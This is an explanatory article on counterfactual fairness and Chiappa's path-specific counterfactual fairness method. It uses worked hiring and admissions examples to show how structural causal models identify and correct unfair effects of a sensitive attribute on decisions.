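# Path-specific counterfactual fairness: the PSCF method and the functional assumptions it needs

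## What are structural equations, counterfactuals and counterfactual fairness?

Path-specific counterfactual fairness is a standard for judging decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, when a sensitive attribute like sex or race may have influenced the outcome. Silvia Chiappa published PSCF, a method for meeting this standard, in 2019. Both build on a simpler criterion, counterfactual fairness, which Kusner, Loftus and colleagues introduced in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017). Under this criterion, a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to a different group. Nobody can observe that other decision, so working it out requires a model of what causes what.

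### A small hiring model

Consider a firm that decides whom to interview. Let $A$ be the applicant's sex (1 for a man, 0 for a woman), $M$ the years of relevant experience, and $\hat{Y}$ the decision (1 for an interview). Suppose every woman in this trade loses two years of experience to career breaks, and the firm interviews anyone with at least four years. A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, so the graph here is $A \to M \to \hat{Y}$. Experience is a mediator because sex influences it and it influences the decision. If the firm also took sex into account directly, the graph would have another arrow from $A$ to $\hat{Y}$.

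The arrows show which variable influences which, but not how. For that the model needs structural equations, one per variable, each a rule that gives the variable's value from its direct causes and a noise term:

$$M = 2A + U, \qquad \hat{Y} = 1 \text{ if } M \geq 4, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

The noise term $U$ stands for everything else that affects this applicant's experience, such as age, luck or a layoff in a bad year. The word "noise" is slightly misleading, because $U$ is a fact about the person that the firm does not observe. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *Causal Inference in Statistics*, contrast it with the error in an ordinary regression. The regression error is what an analyst's imperfect fit leaves over, while the noise term is part of nature and would exist even if nobody had fitted a model. In their account, one setting of all the noise terms corresponds to one individual.

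Unlike an ordinary equation, a structural equation also supports intervention. To intervene on a variable is to replace its equation with a constant and leave every other equation unchanged. Causal researchers write setting $A$ to 0 as $do(A = 0)$. This changes $M$, but setting $M$ to 5 does not change anyone's sex, $A$, because influence runs only along the arrows. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, traces the idea of intervention to the econometricians of the 1940s and 1950s.

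Kusner and colleagues treat "setting" someone's sex or race as shorthand for a combination of more specific changes. Each may be feasible, but nobody could make them all at once. An experiment that randomises the names on job applications, for instance, makes one of these changes by altering the race that an employer perceives.

### Abduction, action, prediction

One applicant is a man with five years of experience, so $A = 1$ and $M = 5$. The firm interviews him. Would it have interviewed him if he had been a woman? We can use the model to answer this in three steps.

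1. Abduction: infer the noise term from what is known. Since $5 = 2 \times 1 + U$, this man's $U$ is 3.
2. Action: replace $A$ with 0.
3. Prediction: recompute everything downstream with the same $U$. Experience becomes $2 \times 0 + 3 = 3$ years, which is below four, so $\hat{Y} = 0$.

The three years are a counterfactual, the value that $M$ would have taken for this person if $A$ had been different and his noise term had stayed the same. This is usually written $M_{A \leftarrow 0}(u) = 3$. The first step makes this value specific to him, because his five years of experience are evidence about his age, luck and so on, and that evidence carries over into the imagined world.

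With more equations there are more noise terms to recover, but the procedure stays the same. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a student, Joe, whose exam score depends on homework and on hours in a remedial programme. All three quantities are in standard deviations from the mean:

$$H = 0.5X + U_H, \qquad Y = 0.7X + 0.4H + U_Y.$$

Joe has $X = 0.5$ in the programme, $H = 1$ for homework and a score of $Y = 1.5$. Abduction gives $U_H = 0.75$ and $U_Y = 0.75$. To find what Joe would have scored with twice the homework, we replace the homework equation with $H = 2$ and keep $U_Y$, which gives a score of $0.35 + 0.8 + 0.75 = 1.9$.

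In both examples the observations determine the noise terms exactly. Often they don't, and abduction then gives a probability distribution over $U$, so the prediction is a distribution too. Some recent work also loosens the requirement that all the noise carry over. In *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026), abduction recovers only a latent "context" for the person, and the model redraws the remaining features, on the grounds that some noise is temporary, such as a neighbour distracting a pupil from homework. Below, the counterfactual keeps a person's noise terms unchanged.

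### Three kinds of question

Suppose $U$ is 1 for a third of the applicants of each sex, 3 for another third and 5 for the rest. Women then have 1, 3 or 5 years of experience and men have 3, 5 or 7. We can ask three different questions about sex and interviews here, which Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) call seeing, doing and imagining in *Causal Machine Learning*.

Seeing relies on records, which show that one woman in three gets an interview, compared with two men in three. Doing concerns the whole population under an intervention. If every applicant were a woman, the firm would interview one in three. The two answers agree in this model because nothing influences both sex and experience, but in general they differ. Kaddour and colleagues give the example of an espresso machine, where the reading on the pressure gauge is a good guide to the boiler pressure, but breaking the gauge and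 forcing it to zero does not change that pressure.

A counterfactual question is about one person, given what actually happened. The man with five years would not have got an interview had he been a woman. The man with seven years ($U = 5$) would still have got one, and the man with three gets none either way. The fall in the interview rate from two thirds to one third is an average of these different individual effects. Answering the population question means averaging over everyone's noise $U$, while answering the individual question means using only the values of $U$ consistent with what we observed about that person.

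Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example in which the last two questions have very different answers. Someone offers you 10,000 dollars for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads rather than tails makes no difference on average, but on that flip you would have won the 10,000 dollars if you had called tails.

These questions form a hierarchy. *A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) states that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one. Even a perfect randomised experiment, which answers the second kind of question, therefore does not by itself answer the third.

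Fairness to an individual is a question of the third kind. Kusner and colleagues considered a weaker requirement, that only the average decision stay the same when $A$ changes. They rejected it because half the population could then face strong discrimination while the other half was strongly favoured. For example, in a variant of the hiring model, let $U$ be $+1$ for assertive applicants and $-1$ for the rest, with half of each sex assertive. Suppose the trade rewards assertiveness in men and punishes it in women, so that $M$ is $4 + U$ for men and $4 - U$ for women. If the firm still interviews anyone with four years or more, half the men and half the women get interviews, but every applicant would have had the opposite result as a member of the other sex.

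### The definition

Write $e$ for everything observed about a person: the actual value $a$ of the sensitive attribute, together with the other features (in the hiring model, just $M$). Let $\hat{Y}_{a'}$ be the decision that the three steps give when the action step sets $A$ to $a'$. Kusner and colleagues call a decision counterfactually fair if, for every person,

$$P(\hat{Y}_{a'} = y \mid e) = P(\hat{Y}_{a} = y \mid e),$$

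whichever decision $y$ stands for and whichever value $a'$ the attribute might have had. Both sides condition on the same facts about the same person, which is the abduction step. They differ only in the value to which the action step sets $A$. In words: given all that is known about this person, the chance of each decision is the same whether $A$ keeps its actual value or takes another.

One can test a decision rule for counterfactual fairness by generating each person's counterfactual and counting the decisions that change. *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty* (2026) describes such a count, with separate totals for refusals that become acceptances and acceptances that become refusals. Counterfactual fairness does not require the decisions to be good, so a firm that made them by lottery would satisfy it.

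The firm in the first hiring model is not counterfactually fair, even though it never looks at sex. Leaving $A$ out of the inputs, a policy known as fairness through unawareness, does not help when sex affects experience. Kusner and colleagues proved that a decision is counterfactually fair if it is based only on variables that are not downstream of $A$. The noise term $U = M - 2A$ is one such variable, so the firm could interview anyone for whom $M - 2A$ is at least 4. The man with five years of experience would then get no interview, and he would not have got one as a woman with three years either.

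To compute $U$, though, the firm has to use the applicant's sex. Kusner and colleagues make the point with car insurance. Aggressive drivers ($U$) have more accidents and also prefer red cars ($X$); people of a certain race ($A$) prefer red cars too, but are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. In linear form $X = \alpha A + \beta U$ and accidents are $Y = \gamma U$. An insurer that predicts accidents from car colour alone overcharges that race. If it runs the regression on colour and race together, it gets

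$$\hat{Y} = \frac{\gamma}{\beta}X - \frac{\alpha\gamma}{\beta}A = \gamma U,$$

which is counterfactually fair.

They also tried the approach on survey records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades. They fitted college grades and entrance-exam scores from race and sex, then based the prediction only on each student's residuals, the parts that race and sex did not predict. Like subtracting $2A$, this recovers the noise terms only if they enter the equations by simple addition. The typical prediction error (root mean square) was 0.918, against 0.873 for a model that used everything, including race and sex. The increase in error was modest, but the study assumed that its own causal model was true, so it could not show that the predictions were fair to actual students.

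### Equal rates and similar people

Most fairness criteria are of the first kind, seeing, and compare groups. The best known is demographic parity, which requires equal acceptance rates: $P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 0) = P(\hat{Y} = 1 \mid A = 1)$. Another, equality of opportunity, requires equal acceptance rates among those who would do well. Both have the advantage that an auditor can check them from records without a causal model. But a decision rule can satisfy demographic parity and still be unfair to every applicant, as in the assertiveness example.

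Researchers have disagreed about whether counterfactual fairness adds anything to demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argued that any counterfactually fair algorithm satisfies parity and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with parity counterfactually fair. Ricardo Silva, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, replied with a counterexample in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He takes a feature that follows a bell curve in each group and scores people by how many standard deviations they are from their own group's mean. The scores satisfy parity because they have the same distribution in both groups, but they are counterfactually fair only if each person would have had exactly the same score in the other group, which parity does not guarantee. Silva grants that counterfactual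 fairness implies parity in simple cases like the corrected hiring rule, which interviews a third of each sex. That implication can also fail, for instance when a decision uses a feature that $A$ does not influence but that is correlated with $A$. Silva's argument is stronger because his counterexample is explicit and the equivalence holds only under strong causal assumptions, which were the point in dispute.

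An older idea, from Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011) in *Fairness Through Awareness*, does concern individuals and requires that similar people get similar treatment. A measure $d$ gives the distance between any two people for the task at hand, and the probabilities of the various decisions may differ between them by no more than that distance. Which decisions count as fair therefore depends on $d$. Dwork and colleagues imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation might supply it, and they counted obtaining it among the most challenging parts of their framework. Loftus, Russell and colleagues (2018), in *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness*, objected that this replaces the problem of defining fairness with that of defining a fair distance.

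Counterfactual fairness compares a person with the same person in another world, so it needs no measure of distance between different people. Its verdicts can look odd to anyone who expects equal treatment for equal CVs. Under the corrected rule, a woman with five years of experience ($U = 5$) gets an interview, but a man with five years ($U = 3$) does not. The rule treats people as equivalent when they have the same $U$, so the woman's male equivalent is a man with seven years. In effect, the causal model replaces the similarity measure, and an employer who doubts the equation $M = 2A + U$ has good reason to doubt the match too.

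Sex affects the corrected score $M - 2A$ in two ways, adding two for men through experience and subtracting two directly. The two effects cancel, and counterfactual fairness concerns only the net effect on each person. *Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) describes this as a shortcoming, giving the example of a start-up where sex has no net effect on any employee's salary but the salary rule still discriminates directly against women. Unless its effects cancel, $A$ may not influence the decision through any path, whether that path runs through an employer's prejudice or through a choice that the applicant made freely and nobody thinks unfair.

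## What does path-specific counterfactual fairness require of a decision?

In autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley had 12,763 applicants for graduate study and admitted about 44% of the men and 35% of the women. Peter Bickel and two colleagues found that, within individual departments, the admission rates for men and women did not differ significantly. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) calls the case a canonical example in the fairness literature.

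In the Berkeley admissions example, the causal graph has two paths from sex $A$ to the decision $\hat{Y}$: a direct arrow, $A \to \hat{Y}$, and a path through the choice of department, $A \to D \to \hat{Y}$. Counterfactual fairness forbids a net effect of the two together. It counts a woman's rejection as unfair if, as a man, she would have chosen a less crowded department and got in, even if the department treated her exactly as it treated men. Chiappa (2019, *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*) objects that the influence through department choice is not unfair as far as the college is concerned, whereas it would be unfair for a department to treat equally qualified men and women differently. She defines a decision as fair to a person if it would have been the same had the sensitive attribute been different only along the unfair paths. A decision about a woman applying to Berkeley is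 therefore fair if the department would have decided the same way had it taken her for a man, with her choice of department unchanged.

American law makes a similar distinction. *Causal Fairness Analysis* links the direct path to the doctrine of disparate treatment, which bars the use of the protected attribute itself. It links indirect paths to disparate impact, under which an employer may defend a practice as a business necessity.

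Whether the department path is fair is a contested judgement. Kusner and colleagues accept it as fair if applicants control their choice of course. Loftus and colleagues point to the conclusion of Bickel's own study that socialisation and education steer women towards crowded and poorly funded fields, so the result may be unfair even if no admissions committee is to blame. The direct path is not always the unfair one. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) describes a college that wants to consider race directly, as affirmative action, while blocking the influence of race through culturally biased tests. The definition does not determine which paths are unfair, so someone has to specify them and defend the choice.

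### Two values of A at once

To state the criterion exactly, we need a counterfactual in which $A$ has one value along some paths and another value along the rest. Take the hiring model again, where experience is $M = 2A + U$ and $A$ is 1 for men. Suppose the firm now asks for four years of experience from men but six from women:

$$\hat{Y} = 1 \text{ if } M \geq 6 - 2A, \text{ otherwise } 0.$$

Suppose also that everyone accepts experience as a legitimate basis for the decision. Then the path $A \to M \to \hat{Y}$ is fair and the direct path $A \to \hat{Y}$ is unfair.

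A woman with five years of experience ($U = 5$) gets no interview. The ordinary counterfactual would turn her into a man with seven years, which changes her experience as well as the firm's treatment of her. We want only the second change, so we write

$$\hat{Y}_1(M_0).$$

The subscript on $\hat{Y}$ is the value of $A$ on the direct path, and $M_0$ is the experience she has when $A$ is 0. $\hat{Y}_1(M_0)$ is a nested counterfactual because one counterfactual is inside another. Her $M_0$ is five years and men need four, so $\hat{Y}_1(M_0) = 1$. The actual decision was $\hat{Y}_0(M_0) = 0$, so it was unfair to her.

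Suppose the firm required four years of experience from everybody. A woman with three years would get no interview, and she still wouldn't get one if the firm took her for a man, so the decision is fair along the direct path. But if she had been a man, she would have had five years of experience and got an interview. The path-specific criterion therefore permits some decisions that counterfactual fairness forbids.

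Path-specific counterfactual fairness also forbids some rules that counterfactual fairness permits. Under the corrected rule, for example, the firm interviews anyone for whom $M - 2A$ is at least 4. A woman with five years gets an interview, but if the firm took her for a man, it would subtract two and refuse her.

With more mediators, we have to say which value of $A$ travels along each arrow. Chiappa uses a graph in which $A$ influences $M$, $L$ and the decision, $M$ influences $L$ and the decision, and $L$ influences the decision. The unfair paths are the direct one and every path that begins with $A \to M$. The only fair path is $A \to L \to \hat{Y}$. With the value $a$ along the unfair paths and $a'$ along the fair one, the nested counterfactual is

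$$\hat{Y}_a(M_a, L_{a'}(M_a)).$$

Here $L$ gets a mixture. Its own arrow from $A$ carries $a'$, but the $M$ that feeds into it is the altered one, $M_a$.

Let $M = 2A + U_M$ be a rating from a former manager who favours men, let $L = A + M + U_L$ be the grade of the applicant's last post, and let the hiring score be $\hat{Y} = A + M + L$. For an applicant with $U_M = 1$ and $U_L = 0$, setting $A = 0$ everywhere gives $M = 1$, $L = 1$ and a score of 2. Changing $A$ to 1 along the unfair paths only raises the rating to 3, the grade to $0 + 3 = 3$ and the score to $1 + 3 + 3 = 7$. The path-specific effect, which is the change in the decision when $A$ changes along the chosen paths only, is 5. One point comes from the direct path, two from the rating itself and two from the rating's effect on the grade. Setting $A$ to 1 everywhere would give a score of 8, with the extra point coming from the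 fair path.

Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in the preprint of *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, give a general recipe due to Ilya Shpitser. The recipe starts at the decision and works backwards through its causes, giving each the value of $A$ for the path in question. Nilforoshan and colleagues instead work forwards from $A$.

Loftus and colleagues extend the Berkeley admissions example by adding a source of funding $F$ that depends on both sex and department. They count the influence of sex on funding as unfair, so the counterfactual is $\hat{Y}_a(F_a(D_{a'}), D_{a'})$. Department keeps its fair value, $D_{a'}$, even where it affects funding.

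In both of these graphs, the first arrow out of $A$ determines whether a path is fair, but this is not true of every graph. In an admissions example from Nilforoshan and colleagues, race influences a student's educational opportunities, which influence both the student's preparation and, for instance through access to coaching, the student's test score. A college might consider the path through preparation fair and the one through coaching unfair. Both paths begin with the same arrow, so the calculation must use two different values for the student's opportunities. *Learning Individually Fair Classifier with Path-Specific Causal-Effect Constraint* (Chikahara, Sakaue and colleagues, 2021) excludes such cases because even the average effect cannot be determined from data.

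### Whose effect has to be zero?

Suppose $\pi$ is the set of unfair paths, $\hat{Y}_0$ is the decision when $A$ is 0 along every path, and $\hat{Y}_{1|\pi}$ is the decision when $A$ is 1 along the unfair paths and 0 along the rest. The difference $\hat{Y}_{1|\pi} - \hat{Y}_0$ is the unfair effect for one person, which is $+1$, $0$ or $-1$ for a yes-or-no decision. Chikahara and colleagues compare three possible requirements on this effect.

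- The average over the whole population is zero: $E[\hat{Y}_{1|\pi} - \hat{Y}_0] = 0$. This is the target of fair inference on outcomes (FIO), a method by Razieh Nabi and Ilya Shpitser.
- The average is zero among people with identical features: $E[\hat{Y}_{1|\pi} - \hat{Y}_0 \mid A = a, X = x] = 0$ for every $a$ and $x$, where $X$ is everything on record about a person besides $A$. Chikahara and colleagues take this version from Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *PC-Fairness*.
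- Nobody's decision changes: $P(\hat{Y}_{1|\pi} \neq \hat{Y}_0) = 0$. Chikahara and colleagues call this probability the probability of individual unfairness, or PIU.

If nobody's decision changes, then the average change is zero in every group of people with identical features, which in turn makes it zero overall. But the average change can be zero overall without being zero in every group, and it can be zero in every group even when some people's decisions change.

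Suppose a university has two departments, physics and English, and half the men and half the women apply to each. Physics admits every man and no woman, while English admits every woman and no man. Changing an applicant from a woman to a man along the direct path has an effect of $+1$ in physics and $-1$ in English. The population average is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(+1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-1) = 0,$$

so the university meets the demand for a zero average. Among people with identical features, who include only applicants to the same department, the average is $+1$ or $-1$. PIU is 1, because every single decision depends on the applicant's sex. Bhadane and colleagues warn of this kind of cancellation at Berkeley: an average direct effect of zero is compatible with departments that are biased in opposite directions.

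Comparing people with identical features exposes the bias here because the department is recorded. It would miss a bias that depended on something unrecorded. In another example from Bhadane and colleagues, half the applicants have a hidden trait. Within a department, the committee admits either the men with the trait and the women without it, or the men without it and the women with it. Each department then admits half its men and half its women, and the average effect is zero for every combination of sex and department, but PIU is still 1.

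Equal admission rates within departments therefore do not show that Berkeley was fair. If something unrecorded, such as technical skill, influenced both the choice of department and the decision, equal rates do not even show that the average effect was zero. Bhadane and colleagues allowed for such hidden causes when they tested the records of the six largest departments. The data fitted a model without any direct influence of sex, but they did not rule out models with one. The paper concludes that whether the admissions were fair cannot be decided from these data.

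### Which demand deserves the name individual fairness?

A zero average effect over the population clearly does not ensure fairness to each individual. Requiring a zero average among people with identical features is a less clear case, and Chikahara and colleagues call it individual-level fairness. But this requirement still concerns a group, and a woman rejected because of her sex gains nothing when another woman with the same record is admitted because of hers. In *Path-specific harm decomposition*, Yan, Frauen and colleagues (2026) make the same point about medical harm, that comparing averages within a subgroup does not reveal how many individuals the treatment made worse off.

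The test is also somewhat arbitrary. If the university started recording the hidden trait, the same admissions would go from passing to failing, although no one's treatment had changed.

The two demands are equivalent when the recorded features reveal all the relevant noise terms. In the hiring model, two women with five years of experience both have $U = 5$, so the average effect over them is also the effect on each. *Capuchin* (2019) likewise notes that the definition of Kusner and colleagues captures fairness to individuals only under certain assumptions. Without such assumptions, only the demand that PIU be zero matches Chiappa's wording, which requires the decision to coincide with the one in the counterfactual world.

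Chikahara and colleagues concede that their condition may be too strict. Kusner and colleagues considered a similar condition for counterfactual fairness, which requires the two decisions to be equal with probability 1, but they preferred to compare the decisions' probabilities. They found the strict version less elegant and doubted that adding independent randomness to a decision is unfair.

Suppose a college admits half its applicants by lottery. If we redraw the lottery in the counterfactual world, half the decisions change and PIU is one half, though nobody would say the lottery discriminates. The natural answer is to treat the draw as a noise term, so that each applicant keeps the same draw in both worlds and PIU is zero. Chikahara and colleagues do this by listing the classifier's random input among the noise terms.

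Kusner and colleagues add that the strict and ordinary versions agree whenever the decision is a deterministic function of the noise terms and features. The versions do agree for their own algorithm, which uses only variables that $A$ does not influence, but not for every deterministic rule. In the hidden-trait example, sex, department and trait determine every decision, yet the two versions disagree.

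A better argument for the weaker demand is that a firm can only choose what to do with a given set of features, so perhaps we should judge it by its decisions for each set. This seems a reasonable standard for the firm's conduct, but it does not make the result fair to each applicant. The main difficulty with requiring a PIU of zero is practical, because PIU depends on two decisions about the same person that nobody ever observes together.

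PIU is the share of decisions that would change, so a PIU of 0.1 means that one decision in ten would. When PIU is not zero, we can't tell from it whose decisions would change or in which direction. Yan and colleagues use a related measure that counts only changes for the worse.

### One formula for many criteria

Wu and colleagues noticed that several causal definitions of fairness differ in just two choices: the paths along which $A$ changes, and the facts about a person that we hold as known. Write $o$ for those facts and $\bar{\pi}$ for the paths not in $\pi$. The path-specific counterfactual effect of changing $A$ from $a_0$ to $a_1$ is

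$$\mathrm{PCE}_\pi(a_1, a_0 \mid o) = P(\hat{Y}_{a_1|\pi,\, a_0|\bar{\pi}} = y \mid o) - P(\hat{Y}_{a_0} = y \mid o).$$

A decision rule is fair, for that choice of $\pi$ and $o$, if the difference is zero. Wu and colleagues also allow a tolerance $\tau$, so that a rule passes if the difference is no larger than $\tau$ in either direction. Familiar criteria appear as special cases:

| Criterion | Paths along which $A$ changes | Facts held as known |
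|---|---|---|
| Total effect | all | none |
| Counterfactual fairness | all | $A$ and all features |
| Direct discrimination in the population | $A \to \hat{Y}$ | none, or $A$ |
| Direct discrimination against an individual | $A \to \hat{Y}$ | $A$ and all features |
| Direct discrimination against a group | $A \to \hat{Y}$ | the other direct causes of the decision |
| Indirect discrimination in the population | paths through features that the law does not justify | none, or $A$ |
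| Indirect discrimination against an individual | paths through features that the law does not justify | $A$ and all features |

According to Wu and colleagues, nobody had studied the criterion in the last row before, probably because it was hard to define and measure.

If $\pi$ is the set of unfair paths and we condition on no facts, the formula gives the population average. If we condition on $A$ and all features, it gives the average among people with identical features. The formula does not cover PIU, because each of its terms is the probability of one decision in one world. In the hidden-trait example, both terms are one half even though the two decisions never agree.

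Kusner and colleagues discuss a quantity that comes closer, which is the probability, given a person's features and the decision they received, that the decision would have been different. They consider it useful for auditing an existing process but reject it for designing a new rule, because a decision that nobody has made yet cannot be evidence about a person's noise terms.

### The baseline and the direction of the comparison

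All of this used 0 as the baseline value, the value of $A$ that stays in place along the fair paths. Switching the baseline to 1 can change the verdict on a person. Here is the firm with a bar of four years for men and six for women, where 1 means an interview:

| $U$ | Years as a woman | Years as a man | $\hat{Y}_0(M_0)$ | $\hat{Y}_1(M_0)$ | $\hat{Y}_0(M_1)$ | $\hat{Y}_1(M_1)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
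| 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

With women as the baseline, we compare $\hat{Y}_0(M_0)$ with $\hat{Y}_1(M_0)$, and the decision changes for people with $U = 5$. With men as the baseline, we compare $\hat{Y}_0(M_1)$ with $\hat{Y}_1(M_1)$, and the decision changes for people with $U = 3$. If a third of the applicants have each value of $U$, PIU is one third with either baseline, but the decision changes for different people.

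The result is odd for men when women are the baseline. A man with seven years gets an interview, and he would still get one if the firm took him for a woman with seven years. He nevertheless counts as an unfair case, because as a woman he would have had five years, which meets only one of the two bars. Chikahara and colleagues define PIU with a fixed baseline like this, and their worked example shows that, for a man, neither of the two decisions compared is the one he received. They mention that one could equally use the reverse comparison.

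Nilforoshan and colleagues and Loftus and colleagues both avoid this by taking each person's actual value of $A$ as the baseline. They then compare the decision someone received with the decision they would have received with $A$ changed along the unfair paths. In the table, this picks out the women with $U = 5$ and the men with $U = 3$. All of them have five years of experience, which is where the firm's double standard makes a difference. This seems the better choice for judging decisions about actual people. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) treats the baseline and the group under study as separate choices, with a symbol for each.

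A fixed baseline can hide a double standard completely. Suppose the firm requires six years from men and eight from women. No woman in this population has more than five years, so with women as the baseline, nobody's decision changes and PIU is zero. With men as the baseline, PIU is one third, because the men with seven years get interviews that the firm would have refused them as women.

The direction also matters for measuring indirect effects. In 2018, Chiappa and Gillam defined the effect through a mediator as the average of $\hat{Y}_1(M_1) - \hat{Y}_1(M_0)$, while Chiappa's 2019 paper uses $\hat{Y}_0(M_1) - \hat{Y}_0(M_0)$. For someone with $U = 3$, the 2018 definition gives 1 and the 2019 definition gives 0. For someone with $U = 5$, the values are reversed. The 2018 definition has the advantage that the direct and indirect effects always add up to the total. In a linear model like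 the hiring score above, the definitions agree because each path contributes a fixed amount regardless of the others.

When the aim is to correct decisions rather than measure unfairness, the baseline determines whose decisions change. Chiappa's method changes decisions only for people who do not have the baseline value, by imposing that value on them along the unfair paths. At the firm with bars of four and six years, no woman gets an interview and two thirds of the men do. If men are the baseline, the firm extends the men's four-year bar to women, and a third of women get interviews. If women are the baseline, the men lose their lower bar, and their interview rate falls to a third while the women's stays at zero. In both cases, the direct path no longer contributes to the gap between men and women, and the remaining gap of one third comes from experience.

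## How does PSCF correct a decision when the equations are linear?

PSCF replaces the features that unfair paths have affected with the values they would have had if $A$ had kept its baseline value along those paths. It then predicts the decision using these values. When the equations are linear, each step is a short sum. Chiappa introduces the method for this case before turning to nonlinear equations.

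### The model and its unfair effect

The linear model has a feature $C$ that $A$ does not influence, such as age, and two mediators, $M$ and $L$:

$$M = \theta^m + \theta^m_a A + \theta^m_c C + \epsilon_m$$
$$L = \theta^l + \theta^l_a A + \theta^l_c C + \theta^l_m M + \epsilon_l$$
$$Y = \theta^y + \theta^y_a A + \theta^y_c C + \theta^y_m M + \theta^y_l L + \epsilon_y$$

The superscript of each coefficient $\theta$ gives the equation and the subscript gives the cause, so $\theta^m_a$ is the amount that $M$ changes when $A$ goes from 0 to 1. The noise terms $\epsilon$ have mean zero and are independent of each other and of $A$ and $C$. As in the earlier example with a manager's rating, the direct path and both paths through $M$ are unfair, and only $A \to L \to Y$ is fair.

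Changing $A$ from 0 to 1 along the unfair paths only changes $M$ by $\theta^m_a$ and, through $M$, changes $L$ by $\theta^m_a\theta^l_m$. Adding up what reaches $Y$ gives the path-specific effect,

$$\mathrm{PSE} = \theta^y_a + \theta^m_a\theta^l_m\theta^y_l + \theta^m_a\theta^y_m,$$

with one term for each unfair path and the coefficients in the order of its arrows.

For a numerical example, let $A$ now be 1 for women and 0 for men, the reverse of the earlier examples, with men as the baseline. $M$ is a rating from a former manager, $C$ a skills test, $L$ the grade of the applicant's last post and $Y$ the hiring score that the firm gave past applicants. We measure everything from a reference level, so negative values are possible and all the intercepts are 0:

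$$M = -2A + C + \epsilon_m, \quad L = A + 0.5M + \epsilon_l, \quad Y = -A + C + M + 2L + \epsilon_y.$$

The manager took two points off women's ratings, and the firm takes another point off their scores directly. Women also held posts one grade higher than men with the same rating, say because they applied for more senior jobs. We accept that influence as fair. The unfair effect is $-1 - 2 - 2 = -5$, and the fair path adds 2.

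### The correction, line by line

A woman applies with $C = 1$, $M = 0$ and $L = 2$. The ordinary prediction of her score is $-1 + 1 + 0 + 4 = 4$. PSCF changes this prediction using the same three steps used to compute any counterfactual.

1. Abduction: solve the equations for her noise terms. $\epsilon_m = M + 2A - C = 0 + 2 - 1 = 1$, and $\epsilon_l = L - A - 0.5M = 2 - 1 - 0 = 1$.
2. Action: set $A$ to 0 in the equations for $M$ and $Y$, but leave it at 1 in the equation for $L$, where its influence is fair.
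3. Prediction: recompute in order. The corrected $M$ is $0 + 1 + 1 = 2$, the corrected $L$ is $1 + 0.5 \times 2 + 1 = 3$, and the corrected score is $0 + 1 + 2 + 2 \times 3 = 9$.

Nobody has scored this applicant yet, so there is no evidence about her $\epsilon_y$, and the prediction uses its average, 0.

The new score is the old one minus the unfair effect, $4 - (-5) = 9$. Chiappa and Gillam present the method in that order in the preprint: they first subtract the effect from the ordinary prediction, and then show that the three steps lead to the same number. (Readers who check the algebra in either version will find a misprint. The formula for $\epsilon_l$ begins with the intercept $\theta^l$, where it should begin with the person's observed $L$.)

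A man keeps his ordinary prediction because he already has the baseline value. A man with the same test result and noise terms as this woman has $M = 2$ and $L = 2$, and scores 7. Her corrected score is two points higher, and the fair path accounts for the whole difference.

For these equations, PSCF reduces to one formula, $C + M + 2L + 4A$, which changes the weight on $A$ from $-1$ to $+4$. The four points compensate women for what they lost through the manager's rating. Like the corrected hiring rule in the first section, PSCF has to use a person's sex to remove its influence.

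### Why L needs correcting too

The firm must correct $L$ as well as $M$, even though the arrow from $A$ to $L$ is fair, because the grade of her last post depended partly on her biased rating. The two points the manager took off her rating lowered her grade by one, which lowers her hiring score by two. If the firm corrected $M$ but used her observed $L$ of 2, she would score $1 + 2 + 4 = 7$, and the effect along $A \to M \to L \to Y$ would remain.

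Removing all influence of $A$ from $L$ would also be a mistake. Setting $A$ to 0 everywhere, as in ordinary counterfactual fairness, gives $L = 0 + 1 + 1 = 2$ and again a score of 7, this time because she has lost the two points she was entitled to through the fair path. The correct value, $L = 3$, comes from keeping $A = 1$ in the equation for $L$ and using the corrected rating.

### How FIO treats the same applicant

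FIO, the method in *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017), removes the unfair effect while fitting the model. An ordinary fit chooses the coefficients that make the records most probable. FIO does the same, but requires the estimated unfair effect to lie in a narrow range, usually around zero. Nabi and Shpitser think of the result as a hypothetical "fair world" that is as close as possible to the actual distribution of the data.

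New applicants come from the actual world, though. This woman's rating of 0 includes the manager's bias, so we cannot use it directly as an input to the fair-world model. Nabi and Shpitser saw no unique way to specify the rating she would have had in the fair world, so they average over all the values of $M$ and $L$ that people with her $A$ and $C$ have in that world.

To compare the methods, Chiappa supposes that FIO learns the true coefficients, except that it sets $\theta^m_a$ and $\theta^y_a$ to zero to meet the constraint. The average rating for someone with her test result is then $C = 1$, the average grade is $1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$, and her score is

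$$1 + 1 + 2 \times 1.5 = 5.$$

PSCF gave her 9, while FIO gives every woman with $C = 1$ a score of 5, whatever her rating and last post. The four-point difference comes from her own noise terms. $\epsilon_m$ contributes two points, one through $M$ and one through $L$, and $\epsilon_l$ contributes the other two. This comparison is idealised because, as Chiappa points out, a real constrained fit need not set these two coefficients to zero, since other combinations also make the total effect vanish.

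Nabi and Shpitser knew that they were ignoring information, but considered this unavoidable because they thought that making the best use of all of it would discriminate. PSCF can use the information because the equations specify one fair rating for this woman, which is 2. FIO requires only the distribution of ratings among people with a given $A$ and $C$, whereas PSCF requires knowledge of how each person's rating would have changed. The choice between them therefore depends largely on how much one trusts the equations about individuals.

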